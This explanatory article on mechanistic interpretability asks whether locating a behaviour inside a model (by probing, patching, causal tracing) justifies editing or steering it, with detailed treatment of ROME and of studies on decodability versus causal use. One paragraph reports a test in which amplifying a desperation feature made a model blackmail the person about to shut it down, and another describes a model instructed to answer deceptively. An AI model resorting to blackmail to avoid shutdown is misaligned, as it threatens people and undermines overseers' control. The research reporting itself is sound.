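# Whether interpretability findings license interventions on model behaviour

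## Finding a part of a model and changing it

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal processes by which a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on data, not from a programmer, so its developers seldom know how it arrives at a particular answer. Researchers look for the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request, and many hope to change the behaviour by changing those parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists modifying internal mechanisms among the field's goals, along with monitoring AI systems for signs of danger and predicting what they will do in new situations.

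Researchers examined networks' internal activity before they tried to change it. Between 2016 and 2019, they built up a rich catalogue of the information they could read out of that activity, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The field still has to be careful about what it concludes from the mere presence of that information. The pressure to act on findings has grown since. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

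### What a language model computes

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a language model should complete with "Seattle".

The model begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swapping each token for a vector, a long list of numbers. GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the dominant design for language models. A transformer passes its vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this at each position:

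new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Because every contribution enters by addition, researchers can ask how much each one pushed the final answer towards "Seattle".

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, then copies transformed information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, puts these through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the activities of the layer's neurons. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the MLP layers do most of the feature extraction from the text.

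After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The prediction is therefore read from the position of "downtown", but it depends on the name "Space Needle", which appears several tokens earlier. At one or more layers, attention has to carry information about the Space Needle forward to the final position.

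An intervention can change a model's weights or its activations. The weights are the entries of the model's matrices, which are set by training and then stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the values the model computes from a particular input, including the residual stream, the outputs of the heads and the activities of the neurons. A change to an activation lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying it, whereas a change to a weight affects every later run. Sharkey and colleagues point out that most current work describes structure in the activations and pays little attention to how the weights produce it.

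### Features and circuits

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to analyse a network neuron by neuron. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time. Researchers have therefore moved from studying single neurons to studying directions in the model's activity. A feature is a direction that tends to go with a recognisable concept, and the further the residual stream points in that direction at a token, the more strongly the feature is active there. On the word "Needle", researchers might hope to find a feature for landmarks or for Seattle.

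A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to express the model's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the dictionary typically holds 16 to 128 times as many directions as the model has dimensions. The word "feature" is sometimes used for any structure that correlates with a concept, but Barez and colleagues reserve it for structures that also have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. Under the looser definition, whether a feature has a causal effect still has to be tested.

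A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a computation. Meng and colleagues proposed one for recalling facts. In their account, MLP layers in the middle of the network add stored information about the landmark at the last token of its name, and attention in later layers copies that information to the end of the prompt, where it is used to predict the next token.

### Ways of finding a part

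Localisation is the claim that a particular part of a network is responsible for a behaviour or holds a piece of information. The least invasive way to gather evidence for it is probing, which trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. To probe for the city a landmark is in, a researcher would run the model on many sentences about landmarks, save the residual stream at one layer, and train the classifier to name each landmark's city from the saved vectors. If the classifier succeeds on landmarks it was not trained on, the city is readable at that layer.

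Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. A researcher might ablate one MLP layer at the word "Needle" and see whether "Seattle" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why zeroing is a rather imprecise test. The same activations may encode that the text is in English, names a certain landmark and states a location, and losing any of this information could change the answer.

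Activation patching, the alternative they recommend, copies internal values from one run of the model into another. Suppose the second prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in downtown". The researcher copies the output of one layer from the Eiffel Tower run into the Space Needle run and checks whether the answer moves from "Seattle" towards "Paris". Both prompts have the same language and sentence form, so a shift in the answer has to do with the landmark.

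Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of patching that needs only one prompt. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original values one place at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the name recovered much of that probability, and they based their proposed circuit on this result.

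Other methods need less compute and rank parts by how active they are or by how sensitive the output is to a small change in them. Zhang and colleagues treat these methods as a first screening before causal tests.

### Ways of changing a part

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal values or weights, made to observe or produce a change in behaviour. Ablation and patching are therefore interventions. Someone who ablates a layer to learn what it does could leave the ablation in place to stop the layer from doing it.

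Steering adds, subtracts or rescales a direction in the model's activity while it runs. To try to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, a common method would be to average the activity over many prompts about Paris, subtract the average over prompts about Seattle, and add the difference to the residual stream. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass in one word, and it answered "Green". When they inhibited one of the features related to green, it answered "Red".

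A weight edit is a lasting change to chosen parameters, made to alter a particular output. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method developed by Meng and colleagues, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern representing the subject retrieves what the model has stored about it. They worked out the pattern for "Space Needle", searched for a matrix output that would make the model say "Paris", and changed the matrix so that the pattern retrieves that output, while disturbing the rest of the table as little as possible. If the edit works, the model puts the Space Needle in Paris in every later conversation, without anyone intervening while it runs.

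People can also get the model to answer "Paris" without knowing where the fact is stored. A user can begin the prompt with "Assume that the Space Needle is in Paris." A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the wanted answer and letting the training procedure determine which weights change.

### The argument from finding to changing

The argument for moving from finding to intervention is that once researchers have found the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, they are justified in changing that part to change the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues organise more than 200 papers into a pipeline with this structure, in which localisation is the diagnosis and steering (their word for interventions of every kind) is the treatment. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) states the idea as a hypothesis to test, that information, once localised,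 should offer a useful point of control. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics in five language models, rejects the inference in its title.

As it stands, the conclusion goes well beyond the finding. It needs at least five further premises.

1. The model uses the information found there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that is merely represented from information that later computations take up. A probe might read "Seattle" off a layer although nothing downstream depends on it. The grass experiment gives an idea of how fine the distinction can be. Goel and colleagues found a second feature that was active on the same word and looked just as green, yet inhibiting it left the answer at "Green". It turned out to matter for a different question, the code that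 web pages use for the colour.

2. Altering the part alters the behaviour. This is a separate premise, because a model could use the information in one place and still have another route to the same answer. The term steerability covers how far a given intervention at a given place changes the target behaviour. To tell the effect of this part from the effect of disturbing the model anywhere, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating randomly chosen components of the same size as a comparison.

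3. The intervention does at least as well as the alternatives. The rivals include a prompt, fine-tuning, and the same intervention at some other place in the model. An edit that puts the Space Needle in Paris nine times out of ten is a success on its own terms and a poor choice if one sentence in the prompt does it every time. Meng and colleagues tested ROME against fine-tuning and against auxiliary networks that learn to predict weight changes.

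4. Little else changes. An edit about one landmark should leave Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If an edit shifts the target by 60 points and three controls by 10 points each, its specificity is 60/90, or two thirds. The figure depends on which controls the researcher thought to include.

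5. The result holds in the conditions of use. People will ask about the Space Needle in other words, in other languages and in the middle of long conversations. A patching experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, is always about a particular set of prompts and says nothing about the model's behaviour on others. A developer may also want to carry the result over to another model, which is a further step.

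Methods for finding a part differ in which of these premises they can support. A successful probe shows only that information is available, which is not enough to establish even the first premise. Ablation and patching test whether a change at that place matters, so they provide evidence about the second. None of these methods includes a comparison with prompting or fine-tuning unless researchers add one.

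### Licence to believe, to experiment and to deploy

How many of the premises must hold, and how firmly, depends on what the finding is meant to justify. A finding licenses an intervention when, together with any further tests the intervention needs, it provides sufficient justification for it. There are grades of licence, and it is useful to compare them with the justification for only accepting the finding.

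A licence to believe that, for example, middle MLP layers supply the Space Needle's location requires evidence about the model as it is, whether or not anyone wants to change that location. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory experiments. In exploratory work, researchers usually patch components one at a time to get an idea of which are involved. In confirmatory work, they start from a hypothesised circuit and typically patch many components at once to check that it covers everything the task needs. An exploratory result is a reason to investigate further, but believing in the circuit should require a confirmatory result.

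A licence to experiment covers trying the change where failure would do little harm, such as on a copy of the model that only researchers use. It requires only a reasonable chance that the change will work or that researchers will learn something from its failure, so a hunch based on a probe may well be enough. Researchers can even experiment before they believe a localisation is correct, since intervening is one of the main ways to find out.

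A licence to deploy covers making the change in a model that other people rely on. All five premises matter here, and the more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence must be. Editing the dosage a medical assistant gives for a drug needs more testing than editing the city a trivia game gives for a landmark, even if both edits use the same method on the same layer. Deployment does not strictly require a correct theory of the mechanism, since a steering direction could in principle pass every test of effect, comparison, specificity and robustness even if the researchers are wrong about why it works.

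Even when a finding justifies an intervention, a person may not be able to carry it out. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of localising methods, probing requires the model's internal states and labelled data, and causal tests require activations, internal states or weights. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window has none of these.

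## What it means to say a behaviour is located somewhere

When researchers report that a model does something in a particular place, such as recalling in its middle layers which city the Space Needle is in, they may mean any of at least five things.

1. The information is decodable here. A probe trained on the activity at this place predicts the information on new inputs better than a stated baseline, such as always guessing the commonest answer.

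2. The model uses the information from here. Under at least some conditions in the rest of the model, changing the information at this place changes what later parts compute. To test this, researchers remove or replace the information and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change.

3. This part is necessary. If researchers take away the part's normal value and touch nothing else, the behaviour fails. They can test this by ablation, or by what Heimersheim and Nanda call noising: copying the part's value from a run on a corrupted prompt (one altered so that the behaviour no longer occurs) into a run on the original.

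4. This part is sufficient. If researchers give the part its normal value in a run on the corrupted prompt, the behaviour returns. This test is called denoising, and causal tracing is a version of it.

5. This part performs a named operation, such as copying a name from one position to another. Researchers have to state the operation precisely enough to predict what a change to the part's inputs will do to its output, and then try changes for which rival accounts predict something else.

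A model uses any part that is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but it can also use a part that is neither. For example, if an output occurs when at least two of three units are on, turning off one unit when all three are on does not stop the output, and turning on one unit when all three are off does not start it.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence they need. Its example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activity at a layer predicts whether the model will refuse, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still cannot claim that they have found *the* refusal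 mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

### A network with three units

A very small network shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Units A and B each equal 1 when the input contains a certain fact and 0 when it does not. The output fires if A + B is at least 1. Unit C copies A and has no outgoing connections.

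| Fact | Intervention | A | B | C | A + B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Fires |
| Present | Set C to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fires |
| Present | Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fires |
| Present | Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fires |
| Present | Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| Absent | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent |
| Absent | Set C to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Silent |
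| Absent | Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fires |
| Absent | Set B to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fires |

The fact is perfectly decodable from C with a probe, but forcing C to either value never changes the output. Nobody could discover this by watching the network run, because A and C are equal on every input. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet near. In the toy network, a person could also read the wiring and see that C has no connection to the output. That is much harder in a transformer, where every component writes to a residual stream that all later layers read.

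A and B are each sufficient for the output, but neither is necessary. Setting either one to 1 makes the output fire even when the fact is absent. When the fact is present, setting one to 0 doesn't stop the output, because the other is enough to reach the threshold. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would therefore see no effect, although the output depends entirely on A and B. Ablating pairs would reveal them, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test.

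Raising the threshold to 2 reverses the result, making each unit necessary and neither sufficient. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising works better for finding parts that must act together, and denoising for finding parts that can stand in for each other. Real transformers contain both arrangements, so it makes sense to run both tests. The order of testing can also change the result. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that restores one part at a time and discards any part whose restoration has no effect. With the threshold at 2, restoring A changes nothing, so the search discards A from the circuit but leaves its value restored. Restoring B then makes the output fire, so the search reports only B, whereas it would have reported only A if it had started with B.

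A component that is sufficient to restore a behaviour may not perform most of the computation behind it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's normal value brings the answer back, because that value already reflects what the head did. Noising shows that the head is also necessary.

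In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) ask which units make up the circuit in nearly the same network as the one above, without C. If a circuit only has to reproduce the output when everything outside it is off, then A alone, B alone and the pair all qualify. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair, which is the accurate description, and leaves a tie between A and B. If researchers instead set A to 1 when the fact is absent, the network fires, but a circuit consisting only of B would not. The same test on B rules out a circuit consisting only of A, which leaves the pair.

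### Information that a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran an early test of whether a language model uses the information a probe can read from it. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final vectors. They deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new classifier, and repeated this until no linear classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. Then they tested how well BERT could predict words from what was left of the vectors.

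When the input included the word to be predicted, BERT got 94% of words right. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, which is good evidence that BERT uses the part-of-speech information. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word prediction at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of deletion, though six is a very small sample.

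The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final layer. In a version of the experiment where BERT had to guess hidden words, deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers made its predictions somewhat worse. BERT may well use the boundaries in earlier layers and leave a trace of them in its final vectors, much as C keeps a copy of A.

Deletion can also destroy more than researchers intend. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. The original method made 779 deletions to remove syntactic dependencies (the grammatical relations between words), and word prediction accuracy fell to 9%. But 779 random deletions lowered it to 5%. Random deletion did more damage for two of the three properties, so in those cases the drop was no evidence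 that BERT used the property. A more precise method needed only 41 deletions to remove dependencies. Accuracy fell to 79%, compared with 94% after 41 random deletions, which is evidence that BERT uses dependencies, though the effect is much smaller than under the original method.

Such tests are easier to judge when the correct procedure is known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but deleting the directions for depth had almost no effect. Blocking a single attention connection, from the closing bracket back to its partner, cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, against 1 point for a random connection,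 so the connection is necessary. The test for sufficiency used patching. Restoring normal values before the second layer's attention recovered essentially nothing, while restoring them just after it recovered everything. Further experiments indicated that the directions for depth help determine where attention goes, so the model may use them even though it can do without them.

The gap also appears in a much larger model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters. The researchers instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, then compared the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe with the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only 12 were on both lists. Ablating shared features flipped up to 27% of answers,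 compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when averaged over five resampled datasets (10.5% against 5.9%). Ablating the features changed the model's answers without making it more truthful. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

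### Selective units and important units

People also infer importance from selectivity. If a unit in an image classifier is active only on pictures of beds, it is tempting to conclude that the network needs it to recognise beds. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They took the class of image on which a unit was most active on average, and scored the unit as follows:

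selectivity = (average on that class − average on all other classes) / (average on that class + average on all other classes)

A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit's importance is how much worse the network did when that unit alone was set to zero. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with importance (0.095). In networks that classify small photographs, the more selective units tended to matter less (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

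Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is barely visible in overall accuracy. Selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of the largest drop in any single class. The two studies are compatible because a unit can be necessary for one outcome and not another, and they measured different outcomes.

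Both relied largely on removing single units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that this can mislead when units are redundant, as A and B are. Removing single units also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units. They therefore penalised selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them perform worse.

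### Two features for green

Sparse features raise the same problem as single units, though they were supposed to be an improvement. The grass experiment comes from *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a note Anthropic's interpretability team published in May. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which *Circuit Tracing* explains is a more interpretable stand-in for a model's MLP layers, trained to approximate them.

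Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it directly promotes. By both measures, the two features looked like features for green. They were also in similar middle layers, but only one of them changed the answer when inhibited.

The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The one that changed the answer feeds into features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The idle one feeds into features for hex codes, which web pages use to specify colours. Goel and colleagues therefore asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting the idle feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature was idle for the question about grass, but not for this one.

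To see whether this generalises, they collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 features that looked alike, where inhibiting only one in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that one, and scored the position of the correct feature:

normalised rank = (position − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random order averages 0.5. With only the texts on which each feature was most active, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the promoted tokens lowered the score to 0.446, and adding the downstream connections instead lowered it to 0.381. With all three, the score was 0.355, equivalent to an average position of about 2.4 in a group of five.

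So the connections help, but they do not replace the intervention. Ten groups is a small test, and the team asks readers to treat its notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that the measure of connection depends on the choice of text, because it also takes into account how often two features are active together.

The same ambiguity can matter for safety. Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it resort to blackmail when amplified. That feature was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it.

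### Comparison with a random network

Méloux and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a method may report a finding where there is nothing to find. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results in AI, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

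Their remedy is to run the whole analysis again on a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest null model has the same design with random weights. If *B* is the number of random networks, and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

A small p means the trained network's score would be surprising if training had contributed nothing. If none of 100 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is about 0.01.

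They applied this test to probes on BERT that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes clearly beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. The information can still be decoded from layers that failed the test, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual words and random layers preserve it. High accuracy alone therefore does not show that the trained layers computed it.

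A finding can pass this test even if the model does not use the information found. To show that a trained layer computes something and that the model relies on the result, researchers need both the null model and the intervention, because each rules out a different error.

### From an effect to a mechanism

If a part passes all these tests, researchers know that it matters but may not know what it does. Hu and colleagues draw on similar difficulties in neuroscience to propose five principles for getting from such results to a mechanism. They add a preliminary principle, that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it. For instance, activation patching can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

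1. Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. A search for important neurons may turn some up even if the computation is spread over many. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode what an animal's task involved after excluding the individually selective neurons.

2. Distinguish information that is represented from information that the system uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

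3. Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. The immediate disruption comes partly from the shock to other regions, so it is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

4. Work out how the roles fit together. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area recovered after researchers briefly silenced one side of the brain, but not when they silenced both. The two sides are partly redundant, like A and B, with the difference that one can restore the other.

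5. Check what stays the same across conditions, training runs and models, and reconsider the original choice of what to study. The algorithm that a circuit carries out can stay fairly consistent through training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change.

The last principle makes intervention harder. A description of the algorithm may be the most reliable finding, but an ablation or a weight edit has to act on particular components, which researchers may have to find again in every new model.

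## From locating a fact to editing it

Facts are a convenient test of whether finding where a model stores something shows where to change it, because a question about a fact has a short correct answer. Researchers can measure how strongly a model favours that answer, look for the part responsible, change it, and count how often the model gives the new answer. In 2022, Meng and colleagues published causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and ROME, a method for editing them. They used the tracing results to decide where to edit, but later experiments have cast a lot of doubt on that step.

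### Causal tracing

Causal tracing compares the probability of "Seattle" in three runs of the same prompt: a clean run, a noised run in which random noise obscures "Space Needle", and a restored run with the same noise but one clean vector put back, at one token and one layer. Meng and colleagues made the noise three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors. They then calculated two differences:

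total effect = P(clean) − P(noised)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(noised)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced a similar prompt, for which the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, that vector's indirect effect would be 0.4, or 43% of the total effect. In practice, researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once (ten in this example), so a trace identifies a range of layers rather than a single vector.

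Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They then restored a clean vector while holding the MLPs at that token to their noised outputs. Restoring it at the lowest layers now had almost no effect, which suggests that those layers matter because of what the middle-layer MLPs do with their output.

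These results are the main evidence for their proposed circuit, in which middle MLP layers supply the fact. They also conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of those layers.

### The rank-one edit

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The key, k, is the pattern of neuron activity that represents the subject, and the value is the matrix's output for that pattern, Wk. Editing the model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

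1. Find the key. They run the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random passages and average the neuron activity at the last token of the name, so that the key depends less on what came before it. This average is k\*.
2. Find the value. They search for an output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". The penalty helps to keep the Space Needle a tower. The result is v\*.
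3. Change the matrix, so that the key retrieves the new value:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the value they want and the value the matrix gives now. C records which key patterns are common in ordinary text, and they estimated it from Wikipedia. The change to W is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which is what "rank-one" means. As a result, every other key k receives the same correction as the Space Needle, scaled by its share:

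share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose, for example, that keys have two entries and that the first is much more active in ordinary text, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1). The output has one entry for Seattle and one for Paris, and it must change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the correction is (−1, +1). C⁻¹k\* is then (0.25, 1), and the Space Needle gets 1.25/1.25 of the correction, or all of it. A subject with the key (1, 0) gets 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, while a subject with the key (0, 1) gets four fifths. Using C moves the disturbance onto patterns that few subjects use, but any subject that shares the rarer part of the Space Needle's key will also move towards Paris.

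Meng and colleagues reported that, on a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time for the edited statement and 88.1% of the time for a paraphrase. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6% and 82.1%. Two auxiliary networks trained on the same kind of data did better than ROME on paraphrases, at 90.0% and 99.3%. The team also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token, and it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly the location identified by the earlier tracing. MEMIT, a 2023 successor, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

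### Whether a trace shows where to edit

Tracing and editing results matched on average, but they could still differ for individual facts. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. It peaked in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

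They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a fraction of the most it could have risen:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.9 has a rewrite score of 0.875, because it achieves an increase of 0.7 out of a possible 0.8. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects tended to have very slightly worse edits. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

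The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores (R² = 0.947), while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. Once we know which layer ROME will edit, tracing the particular fact therefore adds almost nothing to our ability to predict how well the edit will work.

ROME nearly always worked, which is one reason for caution. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last, so much of the 0.947 probably reflects how badly edits go in the last layer, and there was little variation left for a trace to explain. However, the result also held when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, when they located facts by setting activity to zero, and when they switched to GPT-2 XL or another dataset.

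Perhaps inserting a new fact is simply the wrong task for a method that finds an old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants. For a prompt about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, the original task would be to make the model answer "Sweden". The variants were:

- make it give the answer it gave in the noised run
- make "Spain" less likely, which erases the fact
- make "Spain" more likely
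- make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the university's name, which is the closest match to causal tracing.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on five editing tasks. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and causal tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing and edit success were most closely linked for fine-tuning on the fact-forcing task, which has little practical use. Even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

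Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where a model's vectors carry a fact during a run, whereas editing requires knowing where a change would best alter the answer. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. On this view, many layers could hold a given fact, and some of them happen to hold it. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. Hase and colleagues find the view puzzling, because reordering a transformer's layers usually does the model great damage.

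### What tracing did help with

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLP activity at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They attribute the choice to edit MLP layers rather than attention layers mostly to later editing experiments, since both kinds of layer can show large tracing effects. They add that comparing token positions for each fact would be stronger evidence than the average across facts. Their negative result comes from only two models, both small even in 2023, and from short English prompts covering a few kinds of factual relation.

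Later users of ROME seem to have settled for a general rule about where to edit. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at a software toolkit's default layer, without running causal tracing. This saves work and is consistent with what Hase and colleagues found about facts. But a moral judgement about an action is not obviously the same kind of thing as a landmark's city, so the default layer needs to be tested separately for moral judgements.

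### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers tried to locate facts in individual neurons rather than whole layers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to a 2021 finding that individual neurons in MLP layers respond to simple patterns in text, such as periods of time that end in the letter "a", and then shift the probabilities of the next token. In 2022 another team made the stronger claim that such neurons store knowledge, and called them knowledge neurons.

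If a few neurons store a fact, the same neurons should turn up however somebody words the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization*, using three methods of finding knowledge neurons. They scored each fact by dividing the number of neurons that turned up for more than one wording by the number that turned up for any. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts had low consistency by all three methods, with an average score of about 0.03, which means that roughly 97% of the neurons turned up for only one wording.

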